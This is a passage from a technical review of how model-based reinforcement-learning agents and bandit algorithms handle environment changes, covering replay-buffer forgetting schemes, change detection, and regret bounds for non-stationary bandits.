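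These experiments differ from the local change test because the change applies everywhere. When gravity doubles, the agent collects up-to-date experience wherever it goes, so it doesn't have to combine a new fact from one place with old knowledge about another. The same applies to *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), whose agents build on DreamerV3. They needed about 10,000 steps to adapt to a single change in a real model car's dynamics, and about 40,000 to move from a simulated car to the real one. The paper leaves reward changes to future work.

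*Adaptive World Models* (2024) examined how an unmodified Dreamer agent fails when the reward changes, using a simulated runner whose target speed changes between runs. Here too the agent experiences the new reward directly, so its failures reflect difficulty learning a new reward at all more than difficulty propagating it to unvisited states.

Agents built on language models can fail at an even earlier stage. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) tested such agents in environments that change partway through. In 36.3% of the eligible episodes, the agent gave exactly the same description of the environment before and after the change. The share was 65.6% for GPT-6-Luna and 54.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. The agents' descriptions were mostly correct but incomplete, which suggests that they settled on a partial picture early and then missed changes in the factors they had overlooked. The local change test rules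 out this problem because the experimenters put the agent right next to the change.

### What the test does not measure

Placing the agent beside the changed end removes exploration from the problem, so an agent could pass and still never discover a change by itself. The changed payoff also only drops, so the test doesn't measure whether an agent would notice an improvement in an option it avoids. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues call the setup an analytical tool rather than a benchmark. They designed their experiments to isolate one ability, and they say that exploration and other forms of adaptation matter too.

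Under the revised verdict, an agent passes if it reaches a near-optimal return after enough training in the second phase, whether that takes ten visits to the changed end or a million. The ideal model-based agent would need only one visit. Van Seijen and colleagues also chose to ignore how much computation an agent uses, so an agent that replans the whole environment before every move gets the same credit as one that uses less.

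The setting is also narrow. Meinert and colleagues point out that the test covers one small change of reward and resets the agent at the start of every run. A robot that works continuously gets no resets, and its mistakes may have lasting consequences. The test also measures only performance on the current task, so it doesn't check whether the agent could return to the old task if the payoff went back up to 4.

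Finally, passing the test doesn't reveal how the agent passed. Van Seijen and colleagues acknowledge that very different internal processes can produce similar behaviour, and Meinert and colleagues say that claims about an agent's internal structure require inspecting or altering its parts. For example, Q-learning with a replay buffer could pass without a separate model if the agent replaced old payoffs in the buffer with new ones and kept replaying moves from the whole environment.

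A failure is just as ambiguous. The planner that recomputed only its current square failed even though its model had the correct payoff. DreamerV2 failed with a full buffer because its model had the wrong payoff, and with a cleared buffer because its model had the correct payoff but had forgotten the rest of the environment. Wan and colleagues could tell DreamerV2's two problems apart only by plotting the rewards its model predicted in each part of the environment.

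## Keeping an agent's learned model current

In the local change test, a large replay buffer kept training the model on the old reward, while a small one let the network forget places the agent no longer visited. Both failures happen because an ordinary buffer drops its oldest sample when it is full, regardless of where in the environment that sample came from.

Choosing the buffer size carefully doesn't solve this. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues trained agents on an 8-by-8 grid, and two with very large buffers reached near-optimal performance after the reward dropped. By then their buffers held more new payoffs than old ones and still had plenty of data from the rest of the grid. But as the agents kept training beside the changed end, the data from elsewhere became a smaller share of the buffer or left it altogether, and performance fell again.

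### Deleting only nearby samples

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues proposed a local forgetting (LoFo) buffer. When the agent adds a new sample, the buffer deletes only the oldest sample from the same neighbourhood.

For this the agent needs a measure of which states are close together. It gets one by acting at random before its main training, for 100,000 moves in Mountain Car, and training a separate network $f$ that turns each state into a short list of numbers. The distance between two states is the distance between their lists. Training minimises

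$$\sum \Big[\,\lVert f(s)-f(s')\rVert^2 + \Big(B-\sum_{\bar s}\lVert f(s)-f(\bar s)\rVert^2\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $s'$ is a state one action away from $s$, the states $\bar s$ are 128 others drawn at random, and $B$ is a positive constant. The first term pulls neighbouring states together. The second keeps the random states apart. Without it, the network could give every state the same numbers and make all distances 0. The distance function stays fixed after this stage.

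For each new sample, the agent then does the following:

1. It measures the distance from the new state to every state in the buffer.
2. It collects the samples that are closer than a set threshold.
3. If there are already as many as the limit for one neighbourhood, it deletes the oldest of them.
4. It adds the new sample.

In the two-arm example, suppose the buffer holds 100 samples from each room, and an experimenter keeps placing the agent in the last room on the left after its payoff has dropped from 4 to 1. Each visit replaces one old 4 with a 1, and the samples from the other rooms stay in the buffer. If the model predicts the average of a room's samples, its prediction for this room falls below 2 after 67 visits and reaches exactly 1 after 100. If the agent kept every sample, the prediction would fall below 2 only after more than two new visits for every old one.

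In Mountain Car, a neural network version of Dyna with local forgetting reached a near-optimal return after the drop, and no version with an ordinary buffer did. Its buffer held about 30,000 samples at the end, while the best ordinary buffer held all 4.5 million. A handwritten distance function based on the cart's position and speed worked no better than the learned one. Reservoir sampling, which keeps a uniform random selection of everything the agent has experienced, failed, as one would expect, because it retains old payoffs and gradually fills up with samples from beside the changed end.

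PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences of moves, so deleting single samples would leave gaps. For these agents, the buffer keeps the sequences but blanks out the reward of any state that local forgetting has removed. The agent can then still learn from old sequences how the environment moves, without learning the outdated rewards. With this change, both agents adapted in Reacher, the task with the two-bar arm. DreamerV2's estimate of the changed reward ended at about 1, the correct value, compared with about 2.5 when it used a large ordinary buffer. The other target's reward was 2, so the agent with the ordinary buffer had no reason to switch to it.

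The tests changed only the reward. If the dynamics change, for example when a new door joins two distant rooms, the fixed distance function becomes wrong and the agent would have to keep relearning it. Random behaviour must also reach most of the environment during the first stage, and it won't in a large or difficult environment. In Reacher the agent needed only about 25 actions to reach a target, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues expect longer tasks to require better planning as well.

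The neighbourhood settings matter too. In the grid, only small distance thresholds worked, presumably because a wide neighbourhood makes the agent delete correct samples next to the changed ones. In Mountain Car, the buffer kept one sample per neighbourhood. That is enough when payoffs are certain, but with random payoffs the agent would need more samples, and the old ones would take longer to disappear.

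### Separate models for separate regions

Alver and colleagues divide the model as well as the data, using partial models that each cover only some of the states. To decide how many to use, the agent explores at random, learns a distance measure under which states with similar rewards are close together, and groups the states with a standard clustering method. In every run it found three groups, one for the changed end, one for the fixed end and one for everything else.

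The agent also trains a classifier to recognise unusual rewards, using real states paired with invented rewards that never occurred in training. When the reward at one end drops from 4 to 1, the classifier flags the new reward. The agent finds the state's region, clears that region's data, collects new samples and retrains only that region's model. It then continues planning with all three models.

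The partial-model agent removes all the outdated samples at once and then has very little to relearn. This is faster than local forgetting, which removes them one visit at a time. The agent also draws equal numbers of samples from each region. If only 1% of a buffer came from the fixed end, ordinary batches of 32 samples would include about one of those samples in every three batches, so the model could gradually lose the reward there even though the buffer still contained it.

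The simplest version gives each region its own buffer and network, which tripled the memory and computing time. A second version uses one network with a separate output for each region's reward. After a change, the agent freezes everything except the output that needs correcting. This version needs about as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent. Both versions adapted much faster than local forgetting in Mountain Car and the grid, as did the second version with PlaNet and Dreamer in Reacher. The advantage remained when rewards were random and when the zone around the changed end became slippery. The slippery zone is a mild test of changed dynamics, though, because the agent can't leave the zone and a little slipping hardly affects which end it should head for.

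The design fits the local change test closely because that test has only two rewarding places. If a reward appeared somewhere in the region for "everything else", the simple version would clear its data for nearly the whole environment. The classifier might also miss a drop to 0 in the payoff at the changed end. The agent receives 0 almost everywhere, so 0 would not be among the invented rewards the classifier learned to flag. Alver and colleagues note that their method assumes good early exploration and a useful measure of similarity between states.

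### Forgetting everything before a detected change

A change in gravity or wear in the motors affects a robot wherever it goes, so there is no unaffected region whose data the agent needs to protect. Yang designed his changepoint-aware world model, a learned model of the environment, for this situation. A changepoint is the moment of an abrupt change.

The agent is DreamerV3, which already computes how far its prediction of the next internal state is from the state it infers after seeing what really happened. This error jumps when the dynamics change. It also drifts during ordinary learning, so a fixed alarm level would go off by mistake. Yang instead compares each new error with the mean and standard deviation of the last hundred readings, excluding the most recent few. The result, $z_t$, is the number of standard deviations by which the new error exceeds its recent level. A running score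 adds these up:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

The alarm goes off when the score passes 8. If every reading is 3 standard deviations too high, the score rises by 2.5 each time and passes 8 on the fourth reading, which takes 400 frames at one reading every 100 frames. A single odd reading of 3 also adds 2.5, but the score falls back as normal readings follow. Because each reading is compared with the recent level, slow wear shifts that level too and may never set off the alarm.

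After the alarm, the agent limits its buffer to the newest 10,000 samples, down from about 150,000. At first nearly all of these come from before the change, but the next 10,000 samples replace them. The agent keeps training the same networks.

Yang compared this with carrying on as before and with restarting the dynamics model, which resets the part of the network that predicts what happens next but keeps the policy and the part that interprets observations. The table gives average returns on the walking task, where the agent earned about 900 before the change.

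| Change | Period after it | Keeps everything | Restarts the dynamics model | Limits the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 frames | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | Next 60,000 frames | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | First 30,000 frames | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor strength halved | Next 60,000 frames | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Limiting the buffer mainly saved time. The restarted agent performed badly at first because its new dynamics model was untrained, but the gap between the two agents later shrank to within the variation between runs. Neither agent recovered much more than half of its earlier return.

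In these comparisons, Yang triggered the response at the known moment of the change, so the table doesn't show how well the alarm works. He tested the alarm separately by doubling gravity. In three runs, it went off 200 to 1,000 frames after the change, with no earlier false alarm, and the agent then scored about 200 points more than the one that kept everything.

When gravity was raised by only 50%, an agent that kept its old buffer recovered without help, and limiting the buffer hurt performance. The agent that discarded its old data levelled off at about 716.

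### When old data becomes useful again

The harm from forgetting after a mild change led to a broader study, *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Thompson and Konidaris, 2026). It compared several ways of using old data when a change is permanent, when it comes and goes, and when nothing changes. One agent trained on its full buffer, and another only on the newest 10,000 samples. A third kept everything but gave less weight to samples its model predicted badly, and a fourth kept a broad range of past experience.

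| Change | Full buffer | Newest 10,000 | Less weight on badly predicted samples | Broad range of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor strength halved for good | 177 | 323 | 163 | 387 |
| One motor disabled for good | 232 | 404 | 246 | 418 |
| Motor strength halved and restored every 20,000 frames | 481 | 290 | 464 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 936 | 816 |

An agent that kept only recent data scored about 150 points higher after the permanent changes but about 190 lower when the old dynamics kept returning. When nothing changed, an agent that discarded its old data scored about a fifth less, which gives an idea of how much a false alarm could hurt performance. Keeping a broad range of experience did well in every row with a change, but it also reduced the score when nothing changed.

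The third method reduces the weight of samples the model predicts badly. It fails because, just after a change, the model predicts the new samples badly and the old ones well, so the method gives less weight to the data the agent most needs.

Yang and colleagues describe the tradeoff with a simple model in which the agent estimates one number from noisy samples. Discarding old data lowers the average squared error if

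$$(\rho^2-\rho_w^2)\,M^2 \;>\; \sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{w}-\frac{1}{N}\Big)$$

The full buffer has $N$ samples, and a share $\rho$ of them are outdated. Among the newest $w$ samples, the outdated share is $\rho_w$. $M$ is the size of the change, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The left side is the error from averaging in outdated samples, and the right side is the extra noise from using fewer samples.

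Suppose a buffer holds 100,000 samples, 90% of them outdated, and a window holds 10,000 samples, all current. If every sample bears on the quantity being learned, forgetting helps once $M$ exceeds about 1% of $\sigma$, which would favor forgetting after almost any change. But a network learns many quantities from the same data, and if only one sample in a thousand bears on a particular quantity, the window holds 10 relevant samples and the full buffer 100. Forgetting then helps only once $M$ exceeds a third of $\sigma$. In the experiments, using only recent data did not help until the motors lost between 40% and 50% of their strength.

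The size of a change isn't enough to decide whether to discard old data, since the same halving of motor strength favoured forgetting when it lasted and keeping the data when it came and went. Yang and colleagues therefore also measure how well age identifies outdated data, as the probability that a random outdated sample is older than a random current one. This probability was 1 after the permanent changes and 0.54, close to chance, when the change kept reversing. They propose discarding old data only if the probability is at least 0.87 and the motors have lost at least 40% of their strength. They estimate both from how strongly the joints respond to the agent's commands. So far the rule works only in hindsight, on a complete recording. Its thresholds also come from experiments on the same walking task, so other robots may need different ones.

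### Choosing which samples to train on

An agent can also leave its buffer unchanged and train on some samples more often than others. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) starts from the observation that Dreamer trains its model, policy and values on the same samples, although they need different ones. The model has to be accurate in many places, while the policy benefits most from places where the values are reliable.

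For the model, Balloch uses an existing method called Curious Replay, which gives sample $i$ the priority

$$p_i = c\,b^{\,n_i} + (|L_i|+\epsilon)^{a}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has trained on the sample, $L_i$ is the model's latest error on it, and the other letters are constants. Since $b$ is below 1, new samples start with a high priority that shrinks with use. With $b=0.7$, for example, the first term falls to about 3% of its starting size after ten uses. The second term favours samples that the model still predicts badly. Balloch draws 80% of each batch this way and 20% at random, so that the agent doesn't neglect the rest of its experience.

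Dreamer imagines sequences of future moves from these samples and trains its policy and values on them. Balloch trains the value network on the two thirds of the sequences with the largest TD errors, because those value estimates need the most correction. He trains the policy network on the two thirds with the smallest errors, because it would learn bad actions from values that are badly wrong. He calls the whole method dual objective priority sampling.

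Balloch tested the method by changing the thigh length of a simulated walking figure. When the thighs became shorter, the agent adapted about 1.5 times as fast as with random sampling. Curious Replay alone was just as fast, so the special treatment of policy and values seems to have done little to speed up adaptation, though results varied less between runs with it. It did speed up learning from scratch. Balloch notes that the gains differed between scenarios.

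Because the old samples stay in the buffer, this approach is better suited to changes that add something new than to rewards that contradict old ones. Once the model has learned that the left end gives a reward of 1, it predicts every stored reward of 4 badly, so the second term of the formula raises the priority of those outdated samples. The first term works against this by favouring samples the agent has used less, but nothing in the formula marks a reward as wrong.

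### A robot that retrains when its predictions fail

The agents described so far never stop learning, but the agent in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* stops training once its behaviour has settled. While it works, its model keeps predicting observations and rewards 15 steps ahead, and the agent compares these predictions with what happens. If the average error for either moves more than three standard deviations from its recent mean, training starts again, using only data collected after the change was detected. Training ends when the reward, the prediction errors and the training signals inside DreamerV3 have settled.

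After the gear ratio of a random joint was halved, a simulated walker recovered in fewer than 10,000 steps, though it earned slightly less reward than before. A simulated four-legged robot lost two thirds of the speed in one hind leg and regained a stable walk after about 5,000 steps, or four minutes. In one run the robot never settled, and the run was eventually stopped. A real model car, trained only in simulation, drove jerkily and crashed at first, but its driving stabilised after about eight minutes of further training.

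When the researchers then put socks on the car's rear wheels, the car slid in the corners and its reward dropped by about 20%, but the average observation error hardly changed. The error for the car's turning speed had a clear peak, which the average hid. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, had already found that the average can hide a change in a single variable. If one of 20 variables is suddenly off by 2, the average error rises by only 0.1. They suggest monitoring variables separately or in small groups.

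The threshold of three standard deviations is simple, but a single extreme reading can cross it. If the readings were independent and normally distributed, about one in 370 would cross it by chance, or one every 19 seconds for a car that makes 20 decisions a second. Neighbouring readings are closely related, so false alarms should be rarer in practice, but the paper gives no rate for them.

The agent does not try to keep old skills. The researchers argue that any fact about a robot's surroundings may change, and that a car still training on data from before the socks went on would keep cornering too fast. They accept that the agent will relearn slowly if an old situation returns. They also warn that the agent must make a mistake several times before learning to avoid it, which is often unacceptable on a real machine.

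### What each method has to know in advance

| Method | What it needs before the change | Old data it removes | Changes in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local forgetting | A distance between states, learned from random exploration | The oldest sample near each new one | One local reward |
| Partial models | Regions with similar rewards, and which rewards are normal | Everything from the affected region | One local reward, with and without a slippery zone |
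| Changepoint-aware world model | A settled model with a stable level of error | All but the newest 10,000 samples | Gravity, motor strength |
| Dual objective priority sampling | Nothing about the change | None | Length of a limb |
| Self-adapting robot | A fully trained model with steady errors | Everything from before the alarm | Damaged joints, move to a real car, less grip |

Local forgetting works without detecting a change, because new samples replace old ones whether or not anything has changed. Partial models, the changepoint-aware model and the self-adapting robot all have to detect the change, and they also assume something about its extent. If the reward drops at one end of the environment, and an agent discards everything old and then trains only at that end, it will probably forget the other end, as DreamerV2 did when the experimenters cleared its buffer. But dividing the environment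 into regions helps little when gravity changes, because what the agent learned about every region is then out of date.

All five methods respond only to what the agent experiences, so none of them solves the problem of options the agent avoids. If such an option improves, local forgetting has no new samples to replace the old ones, and prediction errors stay too low to set off an alarm.

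## Forgetting and change detection in repeated choices

A learner that avoids an option gets no new evidence about it, so it needs a rule for when to try it again. In a bandit problem, the learner picks one of $K$ options in each of $T$ rounds and receives a payoff between 0 and 1. Its regret is how far its total payoff falls short of that of someone who always picks the current best option. Researchers can work out the minimum regret that any rule for retrying options must incur.

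### An estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty

UCB, the yardstick in the bandit tests of language models, is short for upper confidence bound. In round $t$ it picks the option $i$ with the highest value of

$$\bar X_t(i) + \sqrt{\frac{\xi \log t}{N_t(i)}}$$

where $\bar X_t(i)$ is the average of all payoffs so far from that option, $N_t(i)$ is the number of times the learner has tried it, and the constant $\xi$ (xi) sets the size of the bonus, which is the second term.

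Suppose $\xi$ is 0.5, the best option has an average reward of 0.5, and its bonus is negligible. An option with an average of 0.3 gets another try only when its bonus exceeds 0.2, which happens when it has had fewer than $12.5 \log t$ tries. It will have had about 115 tries by round 10,000 and 173 by round 1,000,000. This works very well if the average rewards never change, because the learner loses only about 35 points from those 173 tries in a million rounds. But each gap between tries is about 8% of the time already elapsed. If the poor option becomes the best just after a try at round 1,000,000, the learner won't try it again for about 83,000 rounds.

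Averaging all history also makes UCB slow to abandon an option that has become worse. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, simulated three options over 10,000 rounds. The first paid off 50% of the time and the second 30%. The third paid off 40% of the time, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it paid off 90% of the time. UCB found the improved option very quickly, because it had rarely tried that option and its bonus was still large. After round 5,000, UCB took a very long time to return to the first option, because 2,000 payoffs averaging 0.9 followed by 5,000 averaging 0.4 still have an overall average of 0.54, which is above the first option's 0.5.

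Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, show that a single change in rewards can make UCB fail badly. At first, every option gives zero reward, so the learner tries them equally often and their bonuses shrink together. For example, with two options, 10,000 rounds and $\xi = 2$, the rewards could change after 600 tries of each option, to 1 for the first and 0.18 for the second. The scores are tied, so the learner has a 50% chance of picking the second option next. If it does, that option's average rises by more than its bonus shrinks, so its score stays ahead and the learner never tries the first option again. It loses 0.82 in each of the remaining 8,800 rounds, or about 7,200 in total.

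Random exploration doesn't fix stale values if the learner keeps all its history. Mendelson and Tadmor consider an option that pays 0 and later rises to 1, while the favourite pays 0.5 throughout. If the learner tried the option 50 times before the change, it needs 50 more tries before the option's average reaches 0.5. A learner that explores more makes those new tries sooner, but it also records more zeros before the change. If a learner explores at random with a fixed probability, its worst-case regret is at least $T/8$, whatever that probability is.

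### Letting old evidence fade

Discounted UCB gives each payoff a weight that shrinks with age. Let $\beta$ (beta) be a number slightly below 1. It is separate from $\gamma$, which discounts future rewards. The number of tries and the average become

$$N_t(i) = \sum_{s=1}^{t}\beta^{\,t-s}\,\mathbf 1[I_s=i] \qquad\qquad \bar X_t(i) = \frac{1}{N_t(i)}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\beta^{\,t-s}X_s\,\mathbf 1[I_s=i]$$

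Here $I_s$ is the option chosen in round $s$, $X_s$ is its payoff, and $\mathbf 1[I_s=i]$ is 1 if that option was $i$ and 0 otherwise. The bonus is $2\sqrt{\xi \log n_t / N_t(i)}$, where $n_t$ is the total discounted number of tries across all options.

When the learner doesn't choose an option, discounting shrinks both sums in the option's average by the same factor $\beta$ each round, so the average stays the same while its weight falls. With $\beta = 0.95$, the weight falls to a tenth after 45 rounds, which makes the option's bonus about three times as large. Eventually the bonus is large enough for the learner to try the option again, and only then can it correct a stale value.

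The same thing happens in discounted Thompson sampling, which Qi, Wang and Zhu (2023) analyse in *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*. Instead of adding a bonus, the learner draws a random value for each option from a bell curve around its estimate and picks the option with the highest draw. The curve of an unplayed option keeps its centre but gets wider, up to a cap. The cap affects how often the learner retries an option with a low estimate. If the favourite's draw stays near 0.9, an option with an estimate of 0.2 beats it in about one round in four once its standard deviation reaches a cap of 1, but in only about one round in 4,300 if the cap is 0.2.

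A shorter memory means more frequent checks, most of which are wasted. Suppose two options always pay 0.8 and 0.5, and nothing ever changes. With $\xi = 0.5$, discounted UCB settles where the two scores are about equal:

| Discount $\beta$ | Rounds until unused evidence falls to a tenth | Share of rounds on the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 45 | 32% |
| 0.99 | 229 | 22% |
| 0.999 | 2,301 | 8% |

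Sliding-window UCB, which Garivier and Moulines proposed, is more abrupt. It computes the average and the number of tries from the last $W$ rounds only:

$$\frac{1}{N_t(W,i)}\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t}X_s\,\mathbf 1[I_s=i] \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{\xi\log \min(t,W)}{N_t(W,i)}}$$

The window covers the last $W$ rounds, whichever options the learner chose in them. If the learner has not chosen an option in those rounds, there is no evidence left about it and the rule treats its score as infinite, so the learner has to try every option at least once in each window.

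### How much regret forgetting causes

Garivier and Moulines bound the number of times the learner picks an inferior option. For sliding-window UCB the two main terms are

$$C\,\frac{T\log W}{W} + W M$$

where $M$ is the number of changes and $C$ depends on how far apart the options' payoffs are. The first term is the cost of forgetting. There are $T/W$ windows, and in each of them the learner has to establish again that the poor options are poor, which takes about $\log W$ tries. The second term is the cost of remembering, because old payoffs can mislead the learner for up to $W$ rounds after each change.

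The two terms balance when $W$ is proportional to $\sqrt{T\log T/M}$. With 100,000 rounds and 10 changes, the recommended window is about 680 rounds. The regret then grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{MT\log T}$. Discounted UCB with a well-chosen $\beta$ has a slightly worse rate, $\sqrt{MT}\log T$. Choosing $W$ or $\beta$ this way requires knowing $T$ and $M$ in advance.

These bounds describe how regret grows, but they can be useless for estimating its size. Qi and colleagues' bound for discounted Thompson sampling grows at nearly the same rate, but it includes a constant of $e^{25}$, about 72 billion, so it exceeds the number of rounds for any realistic horizon. Their method still performed competitively in experiments.

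The bounds of Garivier and Moulines also assume a fixed gap between the best option and the rest. Mendelson and Tadmor let the gap be as awkward as possible for each horizon. They prove that the worst-case regret of sliding-window UCB is then at least

$$\frac{1}{20}\min\left\{T,\;(K\ln T)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}\right\}$$

for every window length, even with at most one change. If the window is short, a tiny constant gap between options forces the learner to keep re-testing. If it is long, a single change can lock the learner onto the wrong option until the old payoffs leave the window. EXP3.S, an algorithm built for payoffs that an opponent may choose, has a regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(KT)}$ on the same problems, so sliding-window UCB is not the best possible rule in the long run. The difference shows only over very long horizons. With two options and a million rounds, the guaranteed loss is about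 1,500 points, while $\sqrt{KT\ln(KT)}$ is already about 5,400.

### Why a rule that excels in a fixed world must do badly after a change

UCB's regret in a fixed world grows only with the logarithm of $T$, and no rule for changing worlds comes close to that. Garivier and Moulines proved that this is unavoidable. For any rule, under mild conditions, there is a changing problem on which

$$\text{regret with a change} \;\ge\; C\cdot\frac{T}{\text{regret without a change}}$$

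where $C$ depends on the payoffs. A rule with logarithmic regret in a fixed world therefore has a regret of at least order $T/\log T$ on some problem with changes.

A rough calculation shows where this comes from. Suppose that in the fixed world the learner tries a poor option $N$ times in $T$ rounds and loses 0.2 each time, so its regret is $0.2N$. Divide the rounds into $N$ equal blocks, so that the option gets about one try per block. Now suppose that in one block the option secretly becomes better than the favourite by 0.2, and afterwards goes back to what it was. The learner sees about one payoff from it in that time. If payoffs are noisy, one payoff can't reveal the change, so the learner behaves almost as it would have in the fixed world and loses about 0.2 in each of the block's $T/N$ rounds. The two losses multiply to

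$$0.2N \times 0.2\,\frac{T}{N} = 0.04\,T$$

The number of tries cancels out when the two losses are multiplied, so the learner can reduce one loss only by increasing the other. If it tries the poor option 173 times in a million rounds, as UCB does, it loses about 35 points in the fixed world and about 1,160 in the changed one. If it tries that option 1,000 times, it loses 200 points in each. The larger loss must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt T$.

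More changes make the problem harder. In *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025) prove that for any algorithm there is a problem with at most $M$ changes on which the regret is at least of order $\sqrt{KMT}$. Their proof compares problems that all change at the same moments, so the bound applies even to a learner that knows the change times. They suspect that the real difficulty is reacting to changes at unknown times.

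### Waiting for an alarm

Discounting and sliding windows forget at the same rate whether or not anything has changed. An active method keeps all its evidence until a statistical test indicates a change, then starts again.

One such test is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) describes how CUSUM-UCB uses it. The learner averages its first payoffs from an option. It keeps two running scores like the one in Yang's changepoint-aware world model, one for payoffs that exceed that average by more than an allowance $\varepsilon$ and one for payoffs that fall short of it by more than $\varepsilon$. When either score passes a threshold, the learner erases that option's history. For example, if an option's average rises from 0.2 to 0.7 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the upward score grows by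 0.4 per payoff on average and passes a threshold of 5 after about 13 payoffs.

Monitored UCB, or M-UCB, uses a simpler windowed test. Cao, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit*, set it out as follows:

1. At regular intervals, the learner plays every option once, whatever the scores are.
2. In all other rounds it follows UCB, using only payoffs since the last alarm.
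3. After each round it takes the last $w$ payoffs of the option it just played and compares the sum of the newer half with the sum of the older half.
4. If the two sums differ by more than a threshold $b$, it erases the history of all options and starts again.

The theoretical threshold is $b = \sqrt{w\log(2KT^2)/2}$, which is high enough to make false alarms rare. With five options and 100,000 rounds, a window of 20 payoffs has a threshold of about 16, but the sums of its two halves can never differ by more than 10, so the alarm could never go off. For a shift from 0.2 to 0.8, the recommended window is about 800 payoffs, and the alarm goes off after roughly 170 new payoffs.

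Besson and colleagues use the generalized likelihood ratio test, which, unlike CUSUM-UCB and M-UCB, needs no advance estimate of the smallest change worth detecting. For every point at which the option's history could be split, the test measures how much better two separate averages fit the payoffs than a single average does. It signals a change when the improvement from the best split exceeds a threshold. With the looser threshold that Huang and colleagues use in practice, detecting a shift from 0.2 to 0.8 over the same horizon takes about 36 payoffs on each side of the change.

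### Why the detector needs forced exploration

Like the alarms that monitor a learned model's prediction errors, these tests can't detect a change in an option the learner never plays. Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2020) point out in *Multiscale Non-stationary Stochastic Bandits* that if such an option becomes the best, the learner can keep ignoring it, and regret then grows in proportion to $T$.

The usual remedy is forced exploration, the first step of M-UCB. Each forced try of a poor option loses some reward, and the learner keeps choosing the wrong option until the detector has collected enough payoffs. Suppose there are five options, 100,000 rounds and ten changes, that each change is in an option the learner otherwise ignores, and that the detector needs 50 payoffs from the changed option.

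| Share of rounds forced | Forced rounds | Delay per change | Forced rounds plus all delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 25,000 | Delay exceeds the time between changes |
| 5% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 55,000 |
| 16% | 15,800 | 1,580 | 31,600 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 500 | 55,000 |

The best share makes the two losses equal, and it grows with $\sqrt{M/T}$. With this share, M-UCB has regret of order $\sqrt{MKT\log T}$, which matches the lower bound except for the logarithm. The proof assumes that changes are large enough to detect and far enough apart to give the detector time to find each one.

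Ding and colleagues relax the first of these conditions. They check each option in a randomly chosen share of about $\sqrt{\log T/T}$ of the rounds. Their method allows small changes if the periods between them are long, and a change half as large needs a period four times as long.

### When the number of changes is unknown

The best share of forced exploration depends on $M$, which a learner rarely knows. The learner can use the number of alarms so far instead. Huang and colleagues make the share after $k-1$ alarms proportional to $\sqrt{kK\log T/T}$, so the learner explores little at first and more if the environment changes often. They prove that this gives a regret of order $\sqrt{KMT\log T}$ even though the learner doesn't know $M$, provided the changes are far enough apart.

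AdSwitch, an earlier method that Besson and colleagues describe, also counts alarms. In addition, it picks a possible change size $\Delta$ at random and plays a rejected option about $1/\Delta^2$ times in a row to check for a change of that size. It picks small sizes less often because they need many plays. *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026) instead uses diminishing exploration, in which forced tries become rarer as time passes since the last alarm. This also removes the need to know the number of changes.

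Huang and colleagues compared several methods in a simulation with five options, 100,000 rounds and changes at random times. Some used klUCB, a refinement of UCB that tries poor options less often. The table gives average regret over 2,000 runs.

| Method | About 10 changes | About 316 changes | About 3,160 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB without detection | 7,563 | 13,877 | 17,044 |
| CUSUM with klUCB | 4,455 | 14,294 | 23,309 |
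| M-UCB's test with klUCB | 3,513 | 12,343 | 23,635 |
| MASTER | 13,289 | 14,764 | 16,481 |
| Likelihood ratio with klUCB (Besson and colleagues) | 976 | 6,225 | 13,334 |
| Likelihood ratio with klUCB (Huang and colleagues) | 972 | 6,191 | 13,247 |

The two likelihood-ratio methods did far better than the others when changes were rare, and almost as well as each other. When changes came every 32 rounds on average, the CUSUM and M-UCB tests did worse than plain UCB, even though they had information about the changes that the other methods lacked. Huang and colleagues' methods detected only 2% to 6% of these changes but still had lower regret than plain UCB.

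MASTER is a general-purpose wrapper that makes an ordinary learning algorithm cope with change without knowing how much change to expect. Its theoretical guarantee is nearly optimal, but Huang and colleagues cite a finding that its test for change never triggers in fewer than 143 billion rounds, which explains why it barely responded to the number of changes here.

### When the learner can skip forced exploration

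The lower bound of Garivier and Moulines applies only if one ignored option can improve while everything else stays the same.

When all options change together, as when a fault alters the readings of every sensor in a plant, a learner can detect the change from the payoffs of its favourite option alone. Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, combine standard bandit rules with an adaptive window. The window grows until some split of it shows two clearly different averages, and then drops the older part. Like standard rules, their method has logarithmic regret if nothing changes. If all options change abruptly together, its regret is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. It has no such guarantee if options change one at a time.

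Besson and colleagues mention a second case, in which payoffs can only fall. An ignored option can then become the best only if the favourite gets worse, which the learner sees happen.

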